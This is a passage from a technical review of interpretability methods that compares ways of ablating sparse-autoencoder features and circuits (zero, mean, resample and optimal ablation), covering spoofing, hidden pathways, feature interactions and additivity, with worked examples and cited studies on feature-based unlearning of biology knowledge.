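Zeroing a feature can also be unnatural when the features that usually accompany it stay active. For example, if an SAE has a feature for Spanish text and many features for individual Spanish words, zeroing only the Spanish-text feature leaves a combination that no text produces. Zeroing a feature for intent to harm is less unnatural, because a crime novel or a pharmacology textbook can mention poisons, victims and doses without any such intent. In general, removing the tested feature from any natural combination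 of active features must leave a combination that also occurs naturally.

Absorption can violate this condition. In the example from Chanin and colleagues, zeroing the "short" feature also removes the information that the word starts with "S", and the general "starts with S" feature stays off.

The reconstruction error also remains when a feature is set to zero. In the SAEs that Li and Subramani used for Gemma 2 2B, the error accounted for 6% of the variance at the first layer and 53% at layer 22, so it may still contain part of a removed concept.

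### Mean, resample and optimal ablation

All the common alternatives to zeroing change the same number. Guo and colleagues write zero- and mean-ablation as one edit with different reference values. If r is the value that replaces the feature's activation, the edited activation is

h + (r − z_j) d_j

and the score becomes

S_j(r) = M(h) − M(h + (r − z_j) d_j)

Setting r = 0 gives the zero-out influence score. In the table, x′ is another text from a reference set, and L measures how far the edited model's output is from the intact model's.

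| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | r = 0 | How does the output change if the feature adds nothing? |
| Mean | r = average of z_j(x′) over the reference set | How does it change if the feature always adds its average amount? |
| Resample | r = z_j(x′) for a random x′, with scores averaged over many draws | How does it change if the feature responds to a different text? |
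| Optimal | r = a*, the constant that minimises the average of L over the reference set | How well can the model do without any information from the feature? |

Miller and colleagues point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the part of a feature's contribution that varies across the reference set. If every text in the set mentions a medicine, replacing the medicine feature's activation with its average changes almost nothing.

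The reference set used to compute the mean activation matters as much as the formula. Suppose a feature's effect is linear, so that each unit of activation adds the same amount, the slope, to M. If the mean comes from the harmful prompts, the mean-ablation scores on those prompts always average to zero, because the prompts above the mean cancel those below it. Taking the mean from matched harmless prompts is more useful, because the average score then equals the slope times the differential activation.

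To see the difference, suppose that in the earlier example with 100 harmful prompts and their matched partners, each unit of the medicine feature adds 0.1 nats to the harmful answer and each unit of the intent feature adds 0.2.

| Feature | Average on harmful prompts | Average on matched prompts | Score with r = 0 | Score with r = harmless average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine names | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
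| Intent to harm | 2.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

With zeroing, the two features look almost equally important. Replacing their activations with their averages on the harmless prompts leaves only the intent feature looking important. Both results are correct. The model needs information about which medicine the user means in order to give the harmful answer, but that information doesn't distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

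Replacing an activation with anything other than zero can also change the output on texts where the feature is off. Suppose a safety feature has an average activation of 4 on requests to hurt someone, but an activation of 0 on one of them. Mean ablation raises the activation on that request from 0 to 4, and if this makes the harmful answer less likely, the score is positive. Mean ablation is therefore one way to find the safety features that zeroing misses.

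Mean ablation usually sets a sparse feature to a value it never takes. The intent feature is always at 0 or 3, but its average on harmless texts is 0.18, which an SAE with a JumpReLU threshold of 2 could not produce. Resampling uses only values that occur, 0 in 94% of draws and 3 in the other 6%. Its average result matches that of mean ablation when effects are linear but can differ when they are nonlinear. Resampling can still create an unnatural combination of activations, since the feature's value comes from one text and everything else from another.

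The best constant, a*, depends on L. If the output is linear in the feature and L is the squared difference, a* is the feature's mean activation. If L is the absolute difference, a* is the median, which is zero for any feature that fires on fewer than half of the texts. Zero can therefore be optimal for sparse features, as well as convenient. In general there is no formula for a*, so researchers have to find it by gradient descent for each feature separately, which is feasible for a shortlist but not for millions of features.

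### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* because an ablation can harm a model's performance both by deleting information the model needs, which is the effect researchers want to measure, and by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. The replacement value may make the model process the text as if it were a different text, or it may conflict with the rest of the activation and cause incoherent states in later layers.

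They reason that if two replacement values both carry no information about the text, both delete the same amount of information, so any extra damage from one of them must come from spoofing. The best constant does the least damage of any such replacement, including a random one, whose damage is an average over constants. The difference between the damage from zeroing and the damage from optimal ablation is therefore entirely due to spoofing. Optimal ablation may include some spoofing too, since perhaps no value is completely neutral.

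Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their reasoning, almost nine-tenths of the typical zero-ablation effect came from spoofing.

The ablation method also affected the ranking of components. The reference ranking came from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on a sentence that has the same structure but different names. Because little changes except the names, this should cause less spoofing than most other methods. Rankings from optimal ablation correlated at 0.91 with the reference, compared with 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zeroing.

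These figures don't carry over directly to SAE features, because attention heads and MLP blocks don't rest at zero. For a sparse feature, the gap between zeroing and optimal ablation is probably much smaller, but for a feature that fires on every token it could be just as large. The optimal ablation loss also measures any departure from the model's normal output. Someone looking for harmful features would first find a* with that loss and then use it as r in the score for harmful output.

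### Circuits under zero and mean ablation

Researchers also use ablation to test circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on a task. In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They also found that a circuit's score depended heavily on such choices, and argued that the score reflected the method as well as the circuit.

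In 2026, Li and Subramani checked whether their conclusions depended on zeroing. They had found circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They repeated the ablations, replacing each activation with its average on altered prompts that had different answers. For each task, they then compared the drop in accuracy from removing its own circuit with the drop from removing another task's circuit.

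For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under zeroing and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits made of single neurons, it was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the neurons were selected. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. Depending on the type of circuit, this extra loss averaged between 11% and 56% of normal accuracy with zeroing, and between 14% and 59% with mean ablation. The largest changes were in the two Llama models, where the extra loss for one type of neuron circuit fell from 48–49% to 36–39%.

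Li and Subramani's main conclusions held under both methods, while Li and Janson found large differences, but the studies measured different things. Li and Subramani removed whole sets of components and counted wrong answers, and two sets of results can correlate strongly even if one method does far more damage than the other. Li and Janson measured how much each component affected the output probabilities. Zeroing may well be adequate for deciding whether a set of components matters to a task but a poor guide to how much each one contributes.

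Li and Subramani also built circuits from SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, but they tested those only with zeros, not averages. The agreement they found therefore covers only heads, MLP blocks and neurons.

### Removing biology knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, describe an experiment in which zeroing SAE features seemed to do nothing useful. They tried to make two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, forget hazardous biology. They used multiple-choice questions from a benchmark of dangerous knowledge and, to exclude lucky guesses, kept only those that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for Gemma 2B.

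Their main example is a feature for evolution, natural selection and adaptation, whose highest activation on the benchmark was 10.88. They chose a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, where the feature fired mostly on the correct option, A. They then clamped the feature to a series of values wherever it was active, in effect varying the strength of the ablation.

| Feature clamped to | Model's answer |
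|---|---|
| 0 | A, with a probability above 0.99 |
| 0 to −5 | Almost no change |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| About −18 to −20 | C, with a probability above 0.99 |

Farrell and colleagues concluded that zeroing is ineffective and that negative values are necessary. This was true for their purpose, which was to change the model's answer, but their result is weaker evidence about zeroing in general because the detailed test covers only one feature and one question. The model was also nearly certain of its answer, A, so zeroing the feature could have substantially lowered its preference for A without visibly changing the probability. Other features or the reconstruction error may also have encoded the same knowledge.

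Some of the questions may not have required biology. Gemma 2B answered 39 of the 172 correctly under every ordering of the options even when it was given only the options, so we should not expect removing biology features to change those answers.

The lack of change at zero helps locate causes because it shows that the model didn't need the feature to answer correctly. The change at −20 shows that a strong push against the feature's direction can overturn the answer. But an SAE never gives a feature a negative activation, and −20 is almost twice as far from zero as the feature's highest natural activation. Muhamed and colleagues also used large negative values, so the same caution applies to their successful removal of biology knowledge.

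Negative values have side effects. In the bat example, values down to about −20 barely damaged the model's predictions on ordinary web text. More negative values increased the damage by several orders of magnitude, though it stayed small in absolute terms. When Farrell and colleagues clamped between 10 and 50 features in Gemma 2 2B, biology scores fell about as much as they did with a fine-tuning method called RMU. Clamping did more harm than RMU to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to predictions on web text.

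In a control experiment, Farrell and colleagues intervened when the biology features were active but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. This worked much less well than using the biology features' own directions in Gemma 2 2B, so the specific directions mattered there, but it worked just as well in Gemma 2B. The biology features in Gemma 2B may therefore have served only to detect biology questions, with any large disturbance being enough to spoil the answer.

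The pattern of answers is also ambiguous. A model that had lost its knowledge would presumably guess, but this one became almost certain of a particular wrong answer on the bat question and answered incorrectly under 19 of the 24 orderings. Farrell and colleagues couldn't say whether such interventions destroy knowledge or replace it with something else.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions produce unnatural states and when this matters. It first proves that mixing parts of two natural activations can easily create an unnatural one. Suppose a model's natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second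 coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc.

The same holds for almost every shape. A set is safe under every possible mixture only if each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others' values. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

Zeroing a feature is one such mixture in the space of feature activations, since it combines a zero from a text where the feature is off with the other values from the current text. Zeroing can stay on-distribution even when the full condition fails. For example, if two features never fire together, turning both on is unnatural, but zeroing either one is not. If they always fire together, zeroing one leaves the other on alone, which never happens naturally.

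Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence for three kinds of intervention, including SAE reconstructions at layer 25 of Llama 3 8B. They compared natural and altered activations using earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of activations into the other. In all three cases, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Because the SAE intervention replaces h with ĥ, its result is another reason to leave the reconstruction error in place when zeroing features.

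They call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. If W is the next layer's weight matrix and v is a change with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the layer's output is the same even if h + v is unnatural. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind. The intervention may then produce the expected answer through a computation the model doesn't normally use.

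Their worked example is a tiny network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. Two natural inputs of class A activate the first and second units, and two of class B activate none. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to the class B inputs.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
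| Natural A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Altered B, first case | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Altered B, second case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both altered inputs change class, so a researcher who looked only at the output would see the same apparent success in both cases. In the first case, the intervention works only through the third unit, which none of the natural inputs activates, whereas in the second it works through a unit that natural A inputs also activate.

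A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a number describing the context. The altered input produced A when the context value was below 0.75 and C when it was above, although without the intervention C required a context value of at least 1. Similarly, an ablation that seems safe on the test prompts could have an effect in other contexts.

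Whether a divergence is pernicious depends on what the researcher is claiming. If the claim is only that an intervention can change a model's behaviour, the mechanism doesn't matter. But if the claim is that a feature causes harmful answers in normal use, the intervention must work through the mechanism the model normally uses. Grant and colleagues also describe a case in which altering one of two contributions that normally cancel exposes the other, though they consider exact cancellation unlikely in practice.

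### A benchmark with planted pathways

Grant and colleagues left open how to recognise a pernicious divergence in a real model, where nobody knows which route is the natural one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen addressed this by building hidden pathways into GPT-2 small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 7B.

Each test model received 24 extra units in a later layer. Each unit responded to one direction in the activation, with a threshold slightly above the highest value on any benchmark prompt. The units therefore stayed inactive on benchmark prompts and left the model's answers unchanged, but an intervention could activate them. Running each intervention with and without the extra units showed which interventions depended on those units.

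Each prompt tested either subject-verb agreement or whether "he" or "she" fitted a noun such as "king". An intervention succeeded if it changed the answer to that of a paired prompt. Liu and Chen called a success "wrong-mechanism" if the answer changed back when they switched off the planted units. They ran about 1.4 million interventions.

On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that an altered activation's distance from natural ones was a poor warning sign of success through the wrong mechanism. They measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the flat surface that best fits the natural activations nearby. In all four models, the AUROC for spotting wrong-mechanism successes was between 0.21 and 0.46. A value below 0.5 means that these successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway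 lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often takes a larger change.

Their own test looks at the later layers instead. It records the range of each later MLP neuron over natural runs with the same answer, then repeats the intervention with every neuron held within its range. If LD is the logit difference after the intervention and LD_c is the same difference with the neurons held in range, the score is

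max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_c)) / (median size of LD on natural prompts)

Suppose an intervention gives a logit difference of 4, keeping the neurons within their natural range reduces it to 1, and the median logit difference on natural prompts is 3. The score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so unnatural neuron activity added as much to the logit difference as a typical natural prompt produces in total.

Three of the four types of planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. The fourth spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each one within its range, so only their combination was unnatural. For this type, Liu and Chen also tried a version that first moves the later activations to the nearest natural pattern.

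| Test | AUROC, neurons out of range | AUROC, every neuron in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding later neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving to a natural pattern, then holding in range | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The results in the first column are strong partly because holding a silent planted unit at its natural value of zero is almost the same as switching it off. In the second column, which is more informative, holding neurons in range scored 0.70 or less in the three larger models. Moving to a natural pattern beforehand raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen, but on the pronoun task it scored only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. No test was reliable for these pathways across all models and tasks.

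Searching for a successful intervention made the problem worse. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that swapping activations along it produces the desired answer. When planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range were present during this training, they accounted for most of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task. Picking the highest-scoring features from a dictionary of millions also searches for large effects, so it could favour features whose removal triggers a hidden pathway, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

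### Evidence from unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often, so Liu and Chen ran the original models through the test that holds neurons in range and counted the successful interventions that scored above 1. For ordinary interventions, such as swapping whole activations, adding an average difference or using DAS, the share was at most 0.8% for any model and task.

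They then made the search harder by barring DAS from the direction it had first found and from the activations' main directions of variation. With only one main direction barred in the larger Pythia model, the search still succeeded 2,232 times, and no success scored above 1. In GPT-2, none of the 210 successes on a task about names scored above 1 either. The model's real signal apparently extends over more directions than the search excluded.

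Qwen was the exception. On verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes of the restricted search scored above 1 when one main direction was barred, and 47 of 155 did when four were. On pronouns, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All these cases came from interventions at the last token and involved neurons that are normally active but had gone beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm that the model never uses this route. Clamping neurons to their usual range can also exaggerate a dependence if later layers react to the clamp.

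The low rates elsewhere do not rule out hidden pathways that keep each neuron in range, which could be common in the original models. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons went out of range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed in range. The test also looks only at MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss pathways that run through attention.

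These interventions swapped activations, added differences between averages or moved along trained directions, sometimes several times further than natural inputs do. None of them zeroed an SAE feature. Zeroing a single sparse feature usually changes much less, so it may trigger hidden pathways less often, but the benchmark has no measurements that show this. Researchers could apply the same test to a feature by zeroing it, holding the later neurons within their natural ranges, and checking how much of the effect remains. Those ranges would be hard to define for harmful behaviour, because they come from natural runs with the same answer, and a harmful answer can take many forms.

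## Measuring features together: when single scores do not add up

A zero-out influence score measures what one feature contributes while all the others stay in place, so the scores of several features don't necessarily add up to the effect of removing them together. A group of features can be entirely responsible for a harmful answer even though each one scores zero.

### Two features, three outputs

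Suppose two features both have activation 1, and the output M is the larger of the two activations. Zeroing either feature leaves M at 1, so each scores 0. Zeroing both lowers M to 0, so their joint effect is 1. If M is instead the product of the two activations, zeroing either feature lowers M to 0, so each scores 1. Zeroing both also lowers M to 0, so their joint effect is 1, half the sum of their scores.

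The pairwise interaction is the part of the joint effect that the two scores leave out:

S_ij = M(h) − M(h − z_i d_i − z_j d_j)

I_ij = S_ij − S_i − S_j

| Output M | Score of each feature | Sum of scores | Joint effect | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Product | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A positive interaction means that each feature can replace the other, and a negative one means that the output requires both. The sign is a convention. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) defines interactions by adding features rather than removing them, which reverses the sign.

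When activations are either 0 or 1, the maximum of two activations is a logical OR and their product is a logical AND. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that disrupting one component at a time reveals both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate. Starting from a disrupted run and restoring one component at a time reveals the inputs of an OR gate but not those of an AND gate.

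Automated searches have the same weakness. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested its search method, ACDC, on a toy transformer containing an OR gate. ACDC found only one of the two inputs because it discards components whose removal makes little difference. Once it has discarded one input of an OR gate, the other becomes necessary, so ACDC keeps it.

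### Shapley values and what they hide

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of removing it over all the orders in which researchers could remove the candidates. If there are K candidates, and v(T) is the output when only the candidates in the set T keep their activations, then

φ_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (K − |T| − 1)! / K! ] · [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

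where the sum is over all sets T that don't contain i, and |T| is the number of features in T.

Two features can be removed in two orders. When M is the maximum, removing a feature first has no effect and removing it second lowers M by 1, so its Shapley value is 0.5. When M is the product, the drop of 1 occurs when the feature is removed first instead, so the value is again 0.5.

Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, which makes them a reasonable way to divide credit. But they are the same for the maximum, the product and the average, although zeroing one feature would lower the output by 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively. They also take a lot of computation. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) notes that exact values require a run for every subset, which means more than a billion runs for 30 features.

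Pairwise interactions can miss redundancy too. If M is the maximum of three equal activations, zeroing any one or two has no effect, so all the scores and pairwise interactions are zero. Only zeroing all three lowers M. Feature splitting could produce much larger groups like this, such as the eleven San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE.

The interaction between two of the three features is 0 while the third is present but 1 once the third is removed. Tsai and colleagues describe indices that average the interaction over the possible subsets of the other features. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every subset the same weight, while the Shapley interaction index gives every subset size the same total weight. With three features, both averages have a magnitude of 0.5, so they show the redundancy that can't be seen in the intact model.

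### Why a linear decoder isn't enough

An SAE's decoder is linear, so the contributions of its features add up exactly in the activation h. Removing several features can still change M by more or less than the sum of their individual effects, because the layers between h and the output are not linear. If M were linear in h, with M = c + w · h, removing a set of features would lower M by the sum of z_j (w · d_j), and there would be no interactions.

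Normalisation is one reason single scores do not add up. Before each attention component and MLP, most models divide the residual stream by a measure of its size, so removing one feature rescales all the others. Suppose an activation has three perpendicular parts with lengths 2, 3 and 6, which gives it a total length of 7. The next component uses only the first part, which is 2/7 = 0.29 after normalisation. Removing the second part shortens the activation to 6.3 and raises that value to 0.32. The second part therefore has a score of −0.03, even though the component doesn't use its direction. If the first part is already gone, removing the second has no effect, so the two interact.

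*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) estimated each GPT-2 small attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the LayerNorm scaling factor held fixed, then compared it with the effect when the factor could change. The average error was 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the error was zero. However, gradient estimates of patching effects didn't improve significantly in the models without LayerNorm, so their errors must come mostly from other nonlinear parts. An SAE feature usually makes up a smaller share of the residual stream than a head's output does, so removing one should change the normalisation less.

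Attention produces interactions because it multiplies features at different tokens. A head decides how much information to move from one token to another by calculating a score from both residual streams. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write both streams as sums of SAE features, which turns the score into a sum of terms of the form

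z_i z′_j (d_iᵀ W d_j)

plus terms for the offsets and reconstruction errors. Here z_i is the activation of a feature at the receiving token, z′_j is the activation of a feature at the source token, and W is a matrix of the head's weights. Each term is a product, as in the AND example, so removing either feature removes the whole term.

Kamath and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with the word "Aunt". The model normally continues with "Sally". They removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the token "Sally", but only within the score calculations of selected heads. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead. The features at the last token were unchanged, but in those calculations they no longer had matching features at "Sally".

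The attention scores then pass through softmax, which turns them into weights that add up to 1. Lowering one token's weight therefore raises the weights of others, so features at tokens that had little weight can start to affect the head's output. MLPs add further interactions. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that a single ReLU unit can implement an OR gate, since 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is 1 if either x or y is 1 and 0 if both are 0.

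### Interactions that come from the output measure

The softmax that turns logits into probabilities can create interactions even if the features' effects on the logits add up exactly. Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, the logit for "Yes" is 4 higher than the logit for "No", and two features contribute 2 each to that difference. The probability of "Yes" is 0.98. Removing one feature lowers it to 0.88, and removing both lowers it to 0.50. Each feature's score is 0.10, but the joint effect is 0.48. Measured in logit difference, each score is 2, the joint effect is 4, and the interaction is zero.

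Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They recommend the logit difference when measures disagree, and it is also the best choice for testing whether effects add up.

KL divergence is a poor measure for testing whether separate effects add up. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) removed ten attention heads together from a model that showed three types of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. For one type, the joint divergence was 0.96 times the sum of the divergences from removing each head separately, and for the other two it was between 1.27 and 1.48 times the sum. The paper interprets the higher ratios as dependencies between heads. But because KL divergence is roughly quadratic for small changes, heads with similar effects would give ratios above 1 even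 if their effects on the logits added up exactly.

### The additivity residual

In October 2026, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the effects of SAE features add up in real models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token, kept a random subset T, and zeroed the rest:

h(T) = h − Σ_(i not in T) z_i d_i

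All other features and the reconstruction error stayed in place, so keeping all 16 features gave the intact activation. There are 65,536 possible subsets. The researchers ran 384 of them per prompt, keeping each feature with a probability of one half, and used 256 to fit a model of the output and 128 to test it. The simplest model adds up one number per feature that is kept:

a_1(T) = θ_0 + Σ_(i in T) θ_i

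A pairwise model, a_2, also has a number for every pair of features, which raises the number of coefficients from 17 to 137. The additivity residual is the share of the output's variance that the best model of order r can't explain:

SAR_r = average of (v(T) − a_r(T))² / variance of v(T)

A SAR_1 of 0.05 means that adding up individual effects explains 95% of the variance. With this sampling, Ma and colleagues proved that the residual consists entirely of interactions among more than r features:

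SAR_r = Σ_(|B| > r) (1/4)^|B| (average interaction of B)² / variance of v(T)

Here B stands for any group of the selected features, and the average is over all subsets of the others.

In the two-feature examples, the four subsets give outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the maximum and 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the product. In both cases, the interaction has size 1 and the variance is 0.1875. The best additive model gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5 and is wrong by 0.25 on every subset. Its mean squared error is therefore 1/16, so SAR_1 = (1/16)/0.1875 = 1/3.

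Ma and colleagues tested six tasks on each of Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, 18 settings in all. The tasks were copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing "he" or "she", recalling facts, completing a sentence with the right name, and comparing numbers. None of them involved harmful behaviour. The median SAR_1 over 1,000 prompts was between 0.015 and 0.082, so individual effects explained at least 92% of the variance on a typical prompt.

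### Comparison with rotated features

These low residuals could just mean that the later layers are nearly linear for such changes, whatever the directions. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature contributions with random mixtures of them that had the same total and covered the same directions. The SAE features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings. The size of the difference varied widely, as it does in these four settings with samples of 100 prompts.

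| Model and task | SAR_1, SAE features | SAR_1, random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.063 | 0.178 |
| Gemma, copying a name | 0.041 | 0.083 |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 |

The comparison may favour the SAE somewhat. Keeping a subset of SAE features leaves each feature at zero or at its normal activation, but a mixture can contain negative amounts of a feature. With three features, for example, one valid mixture is two-thirds of the first plus two-thirds of the second minus one-third of the third. Keeping only that mixture gives the third feature a negative activation, which an SAE never produces. The higher residuals could therefore come partly from off-distribution activations.

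### What pairs add

The pairwise model predicted the order of the test subsets better than the additive model in all 18 settings. Its average rank fidelity (the rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs) was 0.996, compared with 0.978 for the additive model. Models with 120 random three-feature terms in place of the pairs did worse in every setting, so the gain didn't come merely from having more coefficients.

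The pairwise model needs enough data, though. It improved the ranking in only 9 of the 18 settings when fitted on 160 subsets, but in all 18 when fitted on 224. The size of its residuals was still changing at 224 subsets, so the rankings are more reliable than the exact residuals.

Effects added up less well in early layers. In Mistral, the residual for completing sentences with the right name was 0.127 at layer 8 and 0.015 at layer 24. The residual fell between early and late layers in eight of nine comparisons, and usually for the random mixtures too, probably because fewer nonlinear layers remained. The exception was Llama's name-copying task, where it rose from 0.200 to 0.256. Larger changes also added up less well. Halving the amount removed from each feature lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, and raising the number of features from 6 to 20 nearly doubled it for number comparisons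 in Gemma 3 1B, from 0.046 to 0.087.

Combined steering was much less additive. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 exam questions. Individual effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Adding pairwise effects reduced this to 39% and raised rank fidelity from 0.587 to 0.779. Pairwise effects improved the ranking in ten individual subjects and worsened it in four. The use of accuracy may partly explain the weaker additivity, because accuracy changes only when an answer crosses a threshold, whereas the 18 settings used logits.

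### Average effects and single removals

A low additivity residual doesn't show that zero-out scores are accurate. The coefficient θ_i is a feature's average effect over many subsets, in which about half of the other selected features are missing. The zero-out score is its effect when all of them are present.

A feature's zero-out score and its coefficient averaged over subsets can differ even if the residual is tiny. Suppose 14 of the 16 features each add 1 to the output, and the other two together add the maximum of their activations, which are both 1. The 14 additive features contribute a variance of 14 × 0.25 = 3.5, and the redundant pair contributes 0.1875. The interaction accounts for 0.0625 of this, so SAR_1 is 0.0625/3.6875 = 0.017, close to the lowest median in the study. Both redundant features have a zero-out score of 0, but removing them together lowers the output by 1, as much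 as removing any one of the others. Averaging over subsets gives each of them a coefficient of 0.5.

The study suggests that large interactions among the most active features are uncommon in the later layers, at least when the answer is one token and the task is simple. It is unknown whether the same is true of harmful answers, which are usually longer and may depend on features at many tokens. Ma and colleagues changed only one token.

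### Which features to group

Two features can interact only on texts where both fire, though they may fire at different tokens. How often they fire together is a poor predictor of how strongly they interact. *PolySAE* (2026) trained an SAE whose decoder can also use products of features, for example combining "coffee" and "star" into Starbucks. The strength of the learned interactions had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the features fired together.

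Features that rarely fire together can still have the same function. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two features that fired 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together. Adding either one's contribution raised the logit of "aim" by a similar average amount (0.56 and 0.61). Such features rarely interact on a single text, but each fires on only some of the texts, so both can have low average scores. Grouping features by their effects on the output or by their decoder directions would find these features, which a search for joint firing would miss.

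Other evidence of interactions is harder to interpret. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) zeroed four features that were more active where a model showed an unwanted behaviour. The rate of that behaviour stayed at 88%, which the paper attributes to redundant circuits. But strengthening the features had no significant effect either, so they may never have influenced the behaviour. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found that some single features steered Gemma 2 9B better than the whole set they came from, which it attributes to neglected interactions. The same result would occur without interactions if some features in the set pushed the output the wrong way.

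A joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects can also be misleading. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, the study of a cell-biology model, reports that removing two related features together typically had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and calls this redundancy. But features that can replace each other would have a joint effect larger than the sum. A ratio below 1 suggests instead that the features depend on each other, or that the output had little further to change.

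### A joint-ablation procedure

A researcher with a shortlist can test for interactions in six steps, using the logit difference between a harmful and a safe answer as M:

1. Zero each candidate alone and record its score.
2. Zero all the candidates together and compare the joint effect with the sum of the scores.
3. Keep all the candidates at zero except one, restore that one to its normal activation, and record how much M rises. Repeat for each candidate.
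4. Divide the candidates into groups that fire on the same texts, and zero each group as a whole.
5. In groups whose joint effect differs from the sum, or whose members have different scores in steps 1 and 3, zero every pair and calculate I_ij.
6. Repeat the joint removal with random sets of equally active features, to check that the effect doesn't come merely from making a large change.

Step 3 is necessary because interactions can cancel out in step 2. Suppose two of four candidates add their maximum to M and the other two add their product. If all activations are 1, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their sum is 2, which equals the joint effect, so step 2 detects no interaction. Restoring each candidate alone, with the other three still at zero, gives 1, 1, 0 and 0. A feature whose effect simply adds to the others would have the same value in both tests, so the differences reveal the interactions.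 Step 3 also finds redundant groups of three or more, which a search over pairs would miss.

Researchers should calculate the interactions between features on each prompt before averaging, because the same pair can be redundant on one prompt and mutually dependent on another. They should also zero the features at every token where they fire. *Many Are My Names* warns that the same information can be present at several tokens, so a model can still get it from one token after researchers have removed it from another.

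For 20 candidates and 100 prompts, at a tenth of a second per run, the main costs are as follows.

| Test | Ablated runs per prompt | Time for 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero each candidate alone | 20 | 3 minutes |
| Zero all candidates together | 1 | 10 seconds |
| Restore each candidate alone | 20 | 3 minutes |
| Zero every pair within four groups of five | 40 | 7 minutes |
| Zero every pair | 190 | 32 minutes |
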